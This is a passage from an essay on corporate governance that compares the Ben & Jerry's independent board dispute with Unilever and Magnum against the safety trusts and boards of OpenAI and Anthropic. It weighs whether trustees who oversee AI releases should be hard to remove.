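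Despite the settlement, Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had silenced its statements about Gaza. It later accused Unilever of dismissing Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the brand's activism. Ben & Jerry's co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in protest in September 2025.

Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became the new parent of Ben & Jerry's. Magnum soon announced new rules for the independent board, including a nine-year term limit that made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible to continue. She had disputed Magnum's case against her. Magnum introduced the limit during a dispute with the people it would remove, though term limits are common and often sensible. An AI developer could do the same to a safety committee unless its contract fixed the members'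 qualifications in advance.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter compare this history with OpenAI and Anthropic in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). According to Gioino's account, "Ben & Jerry's risk" is the danger that guardians will hurt investors and also defeat their own mission. The directors of Ben & Jerry's provoked the grant of a permanent licence. At OpenAI, directors who distrusted Sam Altman dismissed him, but he returned and most of them left.

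The paper's evidence that guardians hurt investors is weaker than it looks. Unilever lost more than a fifth of its market value in the six months after the 2021 announcement, but that period also includes investors' hostile reaction to its £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in January 2022. Ben & Jerry's was a small part of Unilever, so the Israeli dispute probably explains only some of the fall.

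A supporter of stronger safeguards could reasonably argue from the same history that the Ben & Jerry's directors failed because their power was too easy to get around. Fried objects that the directors could do what they liked and were hard to remove, but Unilever defeated their decision within a year without removing any of them.

### Should trustees be hard to remove?

A safeguard is entrenched if the people it restrains can't easily remove it. Supporters of entrenchment argue that a company will want to remove its safety body just when that body is doing its job. For example, everyone at Anthropic can praise the trust while it agrees with them, but if the trust's directors delay a model worth billions of dollars, the founders and employees will have strong reasons to think the trustees have become unreasonable, whether or not they have.

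Fried thinks the threat of removal makes Anthropic's design workable. In his view, trustees who know they could lose their jobs will push the company in a safer direction but stop before they do too much damage. He told Gioino that governance has to work for decades, so a company should imagine successors who are less agreeable than today's trustees. He concedes that nobody has tested Anthropic's arrangement under pressure.

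His argument is strongest against trustees who choose their own successors, because the public did not elect them and cannot dismiss them. They may grow lazy, use the company to pursue a political cause, or come to share the executives' enthusiasm for speed. Entrenchment would protect those trustees too, so even people who care only about safety should want a way to remove them.

Trustees who give way whenever investors seriously object can win only disputes that matter little to investors. Suppose trustees object to ten releases over twenty years that investors want, and are right about seven. The company gets seven of these decisions right if nobody can remove the trustees, but only three if investors remove them each time they object. A power of removal helps only if its holder can tell the three bad objections from the seven good ones. Investors who lose money from all ten are badly placed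 to do that, as are founders who wanted the releases.

A charter could treat misconduct and disagreement differently. It could let a court quickly remove a trustee for dishonesty or neglect, but make any vote to abolish the trust or reduce its powers take effect only a year later. The founders could still correct a bad design, but they could not use the vote to release the tester's model right away. Anthropic's structure already includes a long delay, since the founders' special share lasts at least 450 days after the group has become too small.

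During the delay, honest but badly mistaken trustees could block harmless models for a year while competitors took Anthropic's customers, and the company might have little left to protect by the time the vote took effect. A shorter delay would reduce that risk, but it would have to last longer than an ordinary safety dispute. OpenAI's 21 days' notice would be too short if a tester needed a month.
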